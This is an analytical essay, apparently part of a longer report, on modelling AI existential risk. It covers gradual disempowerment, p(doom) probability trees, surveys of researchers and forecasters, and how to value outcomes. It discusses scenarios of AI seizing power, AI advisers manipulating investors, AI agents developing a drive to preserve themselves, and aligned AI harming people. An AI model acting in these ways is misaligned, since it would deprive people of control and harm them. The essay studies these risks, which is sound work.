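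But an AI has to be aligned with someone. A government's AI could faithfully help the government rule without relying on its citizens, and a company's AI could serve shareholders while everyone else lost their income. Good advice may not be enough either. Governments have had expert warnings about climate change for decades and still struggle to act together, because each has reasons to leave emissions cuts to others. Aligned AI might do better than a scientific panel if it could also negotiate and enforce agreements. Whether it would protect humanity as a whole depends on how many people it worked for. If it worked for only a few, the result would be closer to the human seizure of power that Bales mentions.

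According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, lasting success would require people to keep effective control of the future while AI becomes better than them at essentially everything, by an ever wider margin. The alternative is to accept disempowerment and try to make it go well, which would be very hard, and harder still if people lost control by accident.

Ownership could preserve some influence after people stop working. Most shareholders already know little about what their companies do from day to day, and they still receive dividends. However, this relies on courts, auditors and regulators, which might also be automated by then. In *What failure looks like*, investors still own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world.

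Ownership also protects wealth better than it protects influence. Suppose human owners and companies that no human really controls start with equal amounts of capital. The owners spend some of their returns, so their capital grows by 20% a year, while the companies reinvest everything and grow by 25%. After fifty years the owners are about 9,000 times richer, but their share of all capital has fallen from 50% to about 11%. People who owned nothing at the start would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that could still tax.

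Elections might continue without giving people much control. Sahoo imagines governments that respond to visible crises and neglect slow problems, until the experts who understood those problems have left. Representatives then approve AI recommendations that no person can evaluate. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Adding procedures for contesting AI decisions and rules that reserve attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. That result depends on how strongly the losses reinforce each other, which is assumed rather than measured.

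### People who fight back

The philosopher Petr Jedlička criticized both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He welcomes their attention to politics and culture but thinks they still treat technology as the force that drives history, while society passively adapts. In his reading, both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He also thinks they describe how systems affect one another but neglect people's capacity to act and the conflicts between them.

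Jedlička first objects that people react to what they believe about a technology, which may differ from what it does. A healthy bank can fail because its customers think it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their lost jobs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause.

Beliefs can then lead to organized action. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include hunger strikers, people who try to corrupt training data, and unions that demand protective rules. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and a movement of people it has harmed.

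Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it global and permanent. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of resistance. Early choices can also be hard to undo. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and he expects that early decisions about AI could similarly shape its later development.

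Personal relationships with AI could push society toward accepting it or resisting it. In one experiment Jedlička cites, children formed a strong bond within days with robots that couldn't speak. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically. Others might resist AI because they feel it restricts their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička concludes that the loss of influence could branch, reverse or suddenly speed up. He uses "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. This break could come before the technological singularity and prevent what people feared. For example, if millions became convinced that AI was about to make them powerless, they might force their governments to stop its development.

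The criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway has a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries, and she describes a capacity for self-correction that diminishes over time. But the people in her 2040 scenario never successfully correct anything. They respond to surveillance by censoring themselves, and their protests add to the disorder. In the numerical example of falling resilience, if people started restoring resilience after ten years, at the same rate AI had worn it away, the chance of getting through twenty years without a collapse would rise from 58% to 92%.

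The earlier stories give reasons why resistance might fail. In *What failure looks like*, some countries slow down and soon fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's production web, governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-assisted security forces could contain a revolt. As Jedlička says, they discuss this only briefly, but it is a reason to doubt that past revolts are a good guide to future ones.

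A modest difference in resistance could determine whether the loss of influence is permanent or tolerable. If people fight back harder as they lose more influence, but need some remaining influence to do so, the calculation with linked domains gains a term r·x(1 − x), where r is the strength of resistance. Without resistance, influence falls below 10% after about 33 years. If r is 0.08, that takes about 74 years, which resembles the delay in Sahoo's simulation. If r is 0.14, influence never falls below half of its present level. The threshold between these outcomes is an r of 0.12.

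Resistance is also likely to work better early. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a mutiny matters to a government that needs soldiers. Gradual disempowerment removes this leverage, so people who wait until the harm is obvious may have little left to bargain with. Jedlička accepts much of this. The direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and he notes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen those in power for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that AI with superior abilities might defeat the corrections that have saved societies before.

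A revolt might not make people safer either, because hospitals and food supplies might depend on automated companies by the time a movement was strong enough to shut those companies down. The revolt could then save people from gradual disempowerment but also be the shock that causes the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. A modeller who adds resistance to either account therefore needs at least two new branches, one in which people regain control and one in which the struggle itself causes the damage.

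## Assigning probabilities to the branches

Each branch of a model needs a probability, but there is almost no historical evidence to base one on. The economists Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities in their tree. Experts have instead published single figures for p(doom), which range from less than 0.01% to almost 100%. Growiec and Prettner therefore choose values of p₁ to p₄ that produce totals close to some well-known public estimates.

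Growiec and Prettner guessed those values and ask readers not to attribute them to the people whose totals they match. For instance, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has mentioned a p(doom) of 10–25%, but the 30% chance of a takeover in the row with his name is Growiec and Prettner's guess. Their paper gives only the totals, but calculating the formula's two terms separately splits each total into the probability of catastrophe at takeover and the probability of delayed catastrophe.

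| Scenario, and the public estimate it matches | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | At takeover | Delayed | Total | Delayed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Yudkowsky, over 95%) | 0.95, 1, 1, – | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Chances Are Slim (Hendrycks, over 80%) | 0.9, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 77% | 7.7% | 85% | 9% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control (Kokotajlo, 70%) | 0.95, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 61% | 12% | 73% | 17% |
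| Aligned ASI Possible (Hinton, 50%) | 0.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 | 25% | 23% | 48% | 47% |
| Radically Agnostic (Bengio, 20%) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% | 33% |
| Machines of Loving Grace (Amodei, 10–25%) | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 9% | 10.5% | 20% | 54% |
| Grok Will Know Better (Musk, 10–20%) | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8% | 7.2% | 15% | 47% |
| Nothing Ever Changes ("superforecasters", 0.38%) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.18% | 0.38% | 47% |
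| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI (LeCun, under 0.01%) | 0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 50% |

The "at takeover" column keeps the assumption that a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, which Greenblatt and Christiano dispute.

The "Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" rows both come to about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, but the delayed share of that risk is 33% in the first and 54% in the second. The larger danger in the first row is that the AI has bad goals when it takes over, while in the second it is, by a small margin, that the AI starts with good goals and can't correct them. Someone who believed the second row's estimates would therefore have more reason to work on corrigibility.

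The probabilities of the good outcomes differ as well. The agnostic row has a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives in the period and a 6% chance of the post-scarcity future. "Machines of Loving Grace" has a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives and people stay in control. "Grok Will Know Better" has a slightly lower p(doom) than the other two, at 15%, and a 65% chance of post-scarcity. A person who reports only a p(doom) of "15 to 20%" could hold any of these views.

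The delayed share doesn't depend on p₁ or p₂, because they multiply both terms and cancel:

delayed share = (1 − p₃)p₄ / [p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

Two people can therefore disagree completely about whether AI will take over and still agree about what share of the danger is delayed. In six of the nine rows, Growiec and Prettner give p₃ and p₄ the same value, which keeps the delayed share below half. This limit results from the values they chose and is not evidence about the world. A p(doom) of 20% is consistent with any delayed share. For example, if takeover is certain, p₃ = 0.2 and p₄ = 0 put the whole 20% at takeover, while p₃ = 0 and p₄ = 0.2 put all of it later.

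### What a cut-off date hides

Most public estimates stop at a fixed date, often 2100, which can leave out most of the risk from a slow process. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.2% a year from now on. The chance of catastrophe by 2100, 74 years away, is 1 − e^(−0.002 × 74), or about 14%. Over 500 years, it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

Someone with very different beliefs could give the same answer for 2100:

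| Belief about the danger | By 2100 | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| A single dangerous moment this century, then safety | 14% | 14% |
| A constant hazard of 0.2% a year | 14% | 63% |
| A hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.0054 percentage points a year | 14% | 99.9% |

A survey with questions only about 2100 can't distinguish these three people, even though one thinks humanity will probably survive for a very long time and another thinks it is almost certainly doomed.

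The cut-off also changes the totals in Growiec and Prettner's table. Suppose that in "Machines of Loving Grace" the takeover comes in 2060, and that an AI unable to correct its goals then creates a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. About 8% of the delayed catastrophes would happen by 2100, so their contribution to p(doom) by that date would fall from 10.5% to 0.8%, and the total would fall from 20% to about 10%. Under Ord's point-of-no-return rule, the total would stay at 20% if the takeover made the later deaths unavoidable.

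Comparisons between published figures often mix these two ways of counting. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They compare this with Ord's estimate of one in six, with about 10 points from AI, and describe both as extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate also covers permanent disempowerment and delayed catastrophes, so some of the gap between 3 and 10 points may come from the different definitions.

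### What AI researchers answer

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys on this question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 round. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

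| What causes the outcome, and by when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, perhaps because mentioning a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

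The time limit made little difference. A constant hazard that gives a 5% chance of catastrophe over a hundred years gives about 40% over a thousand, so people who expected a steady long-term danger should have given a much higher probability when the question had no limit. Perhaps most respondents think AI will either destroy humanity within a century or not at all. They may also have paid little attention to the time limit, since each saw only one version of the question.

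Every respondent also had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist one day. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. This assumption should, if anything, raise the probability of catastrophe, but 9% is well below the 16.2% in the table. Respondents may have given lower answers because they had to divide a fixed total.

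The phrase "future AI advances" covers a slow loss of influence as well as a sudden attack, but the answers don't separate the two, or separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Summaries can easily omit this. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, describes the 14.4% as "extinction risk within 100 years".

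The median of 5% probably isn't the result of people who already worry about AI being keener to take part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Self-selection could still affect the mean, which depends heavily on the people who gave very high answers.

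The same question produces very different results with other samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, surveyed before it began. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their version of the question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

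The newest estimates come from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers. The agreement among models is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text. They also referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so they may partly be repeating human estimates.

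The models also chose a main cause from four options. Of their answers, 88% were loss of control over AI and 10% were competitive pressure, whose description includes people ceding control to AI and becoming dependent on it. Competitive pressure is the best fit for a gradual loss of influence, but also for an automated war that gets out of hand, so the 10% is not an estimate of the slow route either.

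### Two views of what AI is

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out why experts' answers differ. Field asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but didn't ask them for a probability. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied.

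Respondents tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

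Field found that survey respondents who knew less about AI safety research were less worried about AI, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism. The correlation is modest, about −0.23 between knowing one central concept and thinking the risks overstated. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Respondents' views hardly changed after they read a short passage. This is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments.

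The probability of a slow catastrophe can't be inferred from either group's view. None of the nine statements covers disempowerment, and those on control are about whether an AI has its own drives and whether people can switch it off. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool should give a low probability to AI seizing power, but tools can still put people out of work and let governments ignore them. One respondent made this point in a written comment, calling it a misconception that the danger comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

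### What forecasters answer

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record of forecasting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. As Grace and colleagues summarize it, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The question left out disempowerment, and it counted a slow process only if that process killed everyone by then. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless match the 0.38% with a formula that includes permanent disempowerment and has no fixed end date.

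In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and had them examine each other's reasons. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, a wider category than extinction, at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 160 to one.

Over longer periods the difference may be smaller. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), written after an interview with the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. A constant hazard would not easily explain this, because one that gives 0.12% by 2100 would give only about 1.5% over 1,000 years. Unless these sceptics had milder outcomes in mind for the longer period, they must expect the danger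 to grow, or to begin after 2100. Part of the dispute may therefore be about when AI becomes dangerous, although a question that stops at 2100 makes it look like a dispute about whether it will.

The Forecasting Research Institute's latest results, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), bear on p₁ but do not cover extinction or disempowerment. Panel members estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires an AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters.

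In the "Nothing Ever Changes" row, which represents superforecasters, p₁ is only 20%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because transformative AI must also do physical work and Growiec and Prettner don't specify a time period. But if p₁ were 80%, the chance of a takeover would have to fall from 10% to 2.5% to keep the total at 0.38%. The superforecasters of 2026 seem to expect powerful AI, so any who still give a p(doom) that low must think people will keep control of it or it will treat them well.

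Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a more detailed personal forecast. He puts the chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity at 20%. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a dictatorship or a weapon that kills everyone. The total is 44% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, but it would be 44% under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe.

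Alexander also explains that he doesn't lower his p(doom) much for the 40% chance he gives to an international pause in AI development, because a pause might mostly postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries. As he puts it, "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". That is true of a p(doom) with no end date. But a p(doom) that covers only the years up to 2100 would fall sharply if a pause moved the same catastrophe to 2200, because it would no longer count that catastrophe.

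### Adding a catastrophe without a takeover

The tree has no term for catastrophe in a world where transformative AI arrives and people stay in control. The missing term is

p₁(1 − p₂)q

where q, called r₁ earlier, is the chance of catastrophe in such a world.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", transformative AI is certain and takes over in 30% of futures, so q applies to the other 70%. Suppose that in those futures accumulating harms have an 8% chance of causing a global collapse, and that one collapse in four is permanent. The chance of a permanent collapse is then 2%. Suppose also that a small group has a 3% chance of using AI to make itself a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes never occur together. Then q is 5%, the new term is 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%, and p(doom) rises from 19.5% to 23%.

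The same q affects other rows very differently. In "Radically Agnostic", where only a quarter of futures have transformative AI under human control, it adds about 1.3 percentage points to p(doom). In the row that matches Yudkowsky's estimate, it adds nothing, since a takeover is certain whenever transformative AI arrives. In the row that matches LeCun's, it raises p(doom) from 0.01% to about 2.5%.

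Growiec and Prettner already include voluntary handovers among takeovers, so a modeller who accepts their p₂ and then puts gradual disempowerment into q counts it twice.

Suppose that 10 of the 30 percentage points for takeover in "Machines of Loving Grace" are gradual handovers and the other 20 are seizures. By the row's figures, 65% of takeovers end in doom, so the handovers already contribute 6.5 points to the 19.5%. Adding another 6.5 points for "gradual disempowerment" would count the handovers twice and give 26%. The modeller could define takeover more narrowly and move the handovers to the other branch, but p₂ would then have to fall to 20%. The total would still be 19.5%, with 13 points from seizures and 6.5 from handovers.

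To sort a future into the right branch, a modeller can ask whether people could still interfere with AI systems' most important decisions when the catastrophe became unavoidable. If they couldn't, the future belongs in the takeover branch, even if the takeover was peaceful. Otherwise it belongs in q, which includes wars between governments that control their AI weapons and human dictatorships that still command their machines. A modeller would need to divide Alexander's 24 points this way, because they include both AIs with partly bad goals and AIs that faithfully serve a terrible regime.

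Survey answers can also cause double counting. The AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" covers every route to extinction or disempowerment. A modeller who uses the 5% answer as the probability of a takeover that ends badly, and then adds a term for other routes, may be counting routes that the researchers already included in their answers.

### Are the numbers worth using?

All of these figures should be treated with distrust, first because nobody can check them against past cases. Growiec and Prettner also quote a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, because if everyone dies, no user will care about the points lost by predicting survival. Published figures for the same person differ too. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%.

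Small changes in how a question is presented can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1% rather than write 5%. This is a fair argument that respondents meant the numbers they gave, but it doesn't show that they had good grounds for them.

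A model's result could also change a great deal depending on how the answers are combined. The simple average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 1.7%. Neither group holds either view. The choice between mean and median matters in the same way for the AI Impacts survey, where the mean is three times the median.

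AI Impacts argues that such guesses are worth asking for because governments can't avoid making them. A government that lets AI companies proceed without restrictions is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, whether or not it writes down a number. The answers also disprove the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. Both arguments are sound, but they only support using the numbers as rough indications, not putting 16.2% into a formula and reporting the result to three digits.

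A modeller can often avoid choosing a single number. Growiec and Prettner ask how high p(doom) could be before a society should refuse the risk, and make no forecast of it. A modeller can then compare that kind of threshold with the whole range of estimates. For example, if a safety measure is worth adopting whenever p(doom) is above 0.1%, even the sceptical group at 0.12% should narrowly support it. If the threshold is 5%, the two groups will disagree, and averaging their answers won't settle who is right.

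The reasons behind the numbers may be more helpful than the numbers themselves. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from a long-running interview podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, but disagreements like these are open to evidence in a way that a bare "20%" is not.

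Forecasts would be more useful to a modeller if forecasters estimated p₁ to p₄ and q separately, for both 2100 and 2500. The sceptics' views about the next 1,000 years suggest that the estimates for the two dates would sometimes be very different. But people who already struggle to estimate one probability would have to estimate ten.

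## Assigning values to the branches

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do, because they value the outcomes differently. Economists usually start from consumption, the goods and services people use. They convert each year's consumption into welfare, add up the years, and give extinction a score of zero. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

### Why abundance has a ceiling

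Growiec and Prettner convert consumption, C, into welfare with a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here θ is risk aversion, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if θ is 1, about 35% as much if θ is 1.5, and a quarter as much if θ is 2. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C.

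| Consumption | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 49.5 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 0.9999 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1 |

Values can be compared only within a column. If θ is 1, every hundredfold increase in consumption adds 4.6 units of welfare, however rich people already are. If θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1). When θ is 1.5, for example, the ceiling is 2. The first hundredfold increase adds 1.8 units, so any further growth can add at most 0.2.

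Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1 because most estimates based on people's behaviour fall there. They also test lower values, partly because the decision to deploy transformative AI may rest with a few political leaders or company heads who seem unusually willing to take risks.

A low discount rate or a low θ can make the totals infinite. The discounted value of an endlessly growing economy is finite only if the discount rate is higher than (1 − θ) times the growth rate. With θ at 0.7 and growth of 30% a year, the discount rate must be above 9%. At 9% or below, the post-scarcity future has infinite value, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite alternative.

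The formula also uses θ to set both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how willing humanity is to gamble with its existence. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that these attitudes need not match and suggest that later work separate them.

The ceiling limits what people gain from wealth, but not what they gain from living longer. In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth. The medical advances he adds to some of his futures would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which could be worth much more.

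### Where zero lies

Since zero for extinction is only a convention, what matters is how far above it a modeller puts ordinary life.

Growiec and Prettner put the zero point at subsistence, where C is 1, and assume that consumption never falls below it. Under these assumptions, no future with living people can be worse than extinction, although they mention people suffering in a dystopia run by AI.

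Working backwards from one of their results gives the starting consumption of about 47,000 mentioned earlier. Take risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% with one. Growiec and Prettner report that a planner would then accept a probability of immediate extinction, p, of up to 0.00280447 for the chance of a post-scarcity future. At exactly that probability, the two options have the same value:

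W₀ = (1 − p) × W_A

where W₀ is the value of a world without a takeover and W_A is the value of the post-scarcity future. With this risk aversion, welfare in any year is 2(1 − 1/√C). Write C₀ for today's consumption and x for 1/√C₀. Adding up the discounted years gives

W₀ = 2(1/0.03 − x/0.03875)

W_A = 2(1/0.03 − x/0.18)

The last number in each line is the discount rate plus half the growth rate. Solving for x gives about 0.00461, so C₀, which is 1/x², is about 47,000. The results for risk aversion of 1 and 2 lead to the same figure.

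As a multiple of subsistence, 47,000 is far too high. If surviving costs $500 a year, the average person would have to consume $23.5 million a year. If the figure is instead in dollars a year, the zero point is one dollar of consumption a year, which nobody could live on.

### What a year of life is worth

The effect of this starting value is easiest to see in what it implies about the value of life. Economists express that value as the amount of consumption people would give up for another year. Measured in years of their current consumption, it is

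v = u(C) / (u′(C) × C)

where u′(C) is the welfare from one extra unit of consumption. For risk aversion of 1.5, this simplifies to 2(√C − 1). With C at 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or roughly $20 million if the units are dollars. Growiec and Prettner don't report this figure, but it follows from their formula and the starting value behind their table.

Jones bases his figure on typical US estimates, which value the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones adds a constant to his welfare formula and adjusts it so that this ratio is six at any level of risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner's implied value is about 70 times higher.

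| Risk aversion | Year of life, Growiec and Prettner | Year of life, Jones's method | Share of maximum welfare reached today, Growiec and Prettner | Share reached today, Jones's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years of consumption | 6 | No maximum | No maximum |
| 1.5 | 432 | 6 | 99.5% | 75% |
| 2 | 46,999 | 6 | 99.998% | 86% |

With risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today already have 99.5% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them. The planner is therefore much less willing to risk extinction for growth than the evidence on the value of life would justify. Under Jones's method, abundance could still raise yearly welfare by a third.

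The table also shows that raising risk aversion in Growiec and Prettner's model makes extra consumption lose its value faster and raises the value of a year of life from 11 years of consumption to 47,000. A reader who compares their results for different levels of risk aversion can't tell how much of the difference comes from each effect. Jones avoids this by adjusting his constant.

Jones's calibration also has a problem, because it fits average Americans much better than poor people. With risk aversion of 2, his formula gives a year of life no value at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. With risk aversion of 1.5, that threshold falls to about $2,500, which is still too high. If people today consume a hundred times what they need to survive, Growiec and Prettner's formula values a year of life at 18 years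 of consumption. That is three times Jones's figure, and easier to defend than 430 years.

A modeller who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should add that extra loss explicitly, rather than use it to defend the higher number. Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree. But the size of any extra loss shouldn't depend on the currency unit, as it does here. Counting consumption in cents would raise the value of a year of life from about 430 years of consumption to about 4,300.

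People also differ in how much they value their own lives. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes half the average values it at 2.5. Poorer people would therefore accept more risk for the same growth. Calculations with a single planner remove this conflict by assuming that everyone consumes the average.

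### How the discount rate treats distant people

Growiec and Prettner let the discount rate reflect several motives, including short-sightedness and people's fear of their own death or of extinction. This can count extinction risk twice if the model already includes a hazard rate for extinction. In that case, fear of extinction should raise the discount rate only if people care about extinction more than its probability alone would suggest.

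The discount rate determines how much distant people count. At 3% a year, welfare more than 200 years from now makes up 0.25% of the value of an endless, constant stream of welfare, and one person today has the same weight as about 3.3 million equally happy people living 500 years from now. At 0.2%, welfare after the first 200 years makes up 67% of the value, and one person today has the same weight as fewer than three people living 500 years from now.

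People who object to the first set of figures may accept discounting within a lifetime but reject it between generations. The formula can't represent that distinction because it applies one rate to everybody. Growiec and Prettner also keep the rate fixed, although they mention that it might fall towards zero if medicine made lives much longer.

Population growth lowers the effective discount rate for a planner who counts everyone's welfare. If each person's future welfare loses 3% of its weight a year but the population grows by 1%, the total loses only 2%. The first fifty years then hold 63% of the value of an endless constant stream, instead of 78% at the 3% rate, so a catastrophe after fifty years is a larger loss.

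### Total, average or worst-off

Whether population growth should count at all depends on whose welfare the planner wants to increase. Growiec and Prettner describe three traditions. A Benthamite planner maximizes total welfare, a Millian planner maximizes average welfare, and a Rawlsian planner cares only about the worst-off person. These planners can rank the same futures in three different ways, as these invented examples show.

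| Future | Total welfare | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion people at 2.0 and 1 billion at 0.2 | 18.2 billion | 1.82 | 0.2 |
| 40 billion people at 0.5 | 20 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 billion people at 1.5 | 15 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Benthamite chooses 40 billion people, the Millian chooses the unequal future, and the Rawlsian chooses equality.

These differences would matter more after a takeover, because the AI could control the size of the population and redistribute anything. Growiec and Prettner warn that a Benthamite AI might create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living, and that a Millian AI might keep the population small, by methods ranging from birth control to killing. They conclude that many people could fare badly even under an AI that is aligned in principle.

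The paper's calculations treat its best branch, a takeover by an aligned, corrigible AI, as pure gain, with faster growth and no costs. There is good reason to doubt the value given to this branch, because the formula uses one consumption level for everybody. It would give the same score to a future in which wealth is shared and one in which a few people own nearly everything.

### Comfort without power

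Consumption is also the only thing in the formula that affects how good a life is. If people lived in luxury under an AI they could never overrule, the formula would give their lives the same value as those of equally rich people who governed themselves. That value is too high, but the zero that Growiec and Prettner assign to every misaligned takeover is too low.

One way to choose a score is to ask which gambles people would accept. Suppose a free post-scarcity future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If someone is indifferent between the certainty of comfortable powerlessness and a gamble with a 30% chance of the free future and a 70% chance of extinction, they value powerlessness at 30.

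The expected loss from a misaligned takeover depends on the value assigned to survival without control. Greenblatt's figures split a 10% chance of takeover into 2.5% for extinction and 7.5% for survival without control. On a scale where a future without takeover is worth 100, the expected loss is 10 if both outcomes are worth zero. If survival without control is worth 30, the loss falls to 7.75, and if it is worth 80, the loss falls to 4. These totals leave out the many deaths Greenblatt expects even when humanity survives.

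A modeller could also build the loss of power into each year's score, for example by multiplying welfare by 0.3 + 0.7x, where x is the share of today's influence that people still have. A sudden takeover, by reducing x to zero, would cut every later year to 30% of its value. Under gradual disempowerment, the value would fall over time, and the modeller would not have to choose a date for the catastrophe. The 0.3 is a moral judgement that people will disagree about, but it is easier to debate than a zero that comes from assuming everyone is dead.

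### Good futures that fall far short

A free and prosperous future might also deserve a value well below the maximum. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. He gives the example of an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and a future that, if humanity survives, is 10% as good as the best feasible one.

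Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of survival (80%) by the value of the future if we survive (10% of the best feasible value), which gives 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%. On these numbers, improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating catastrophe.

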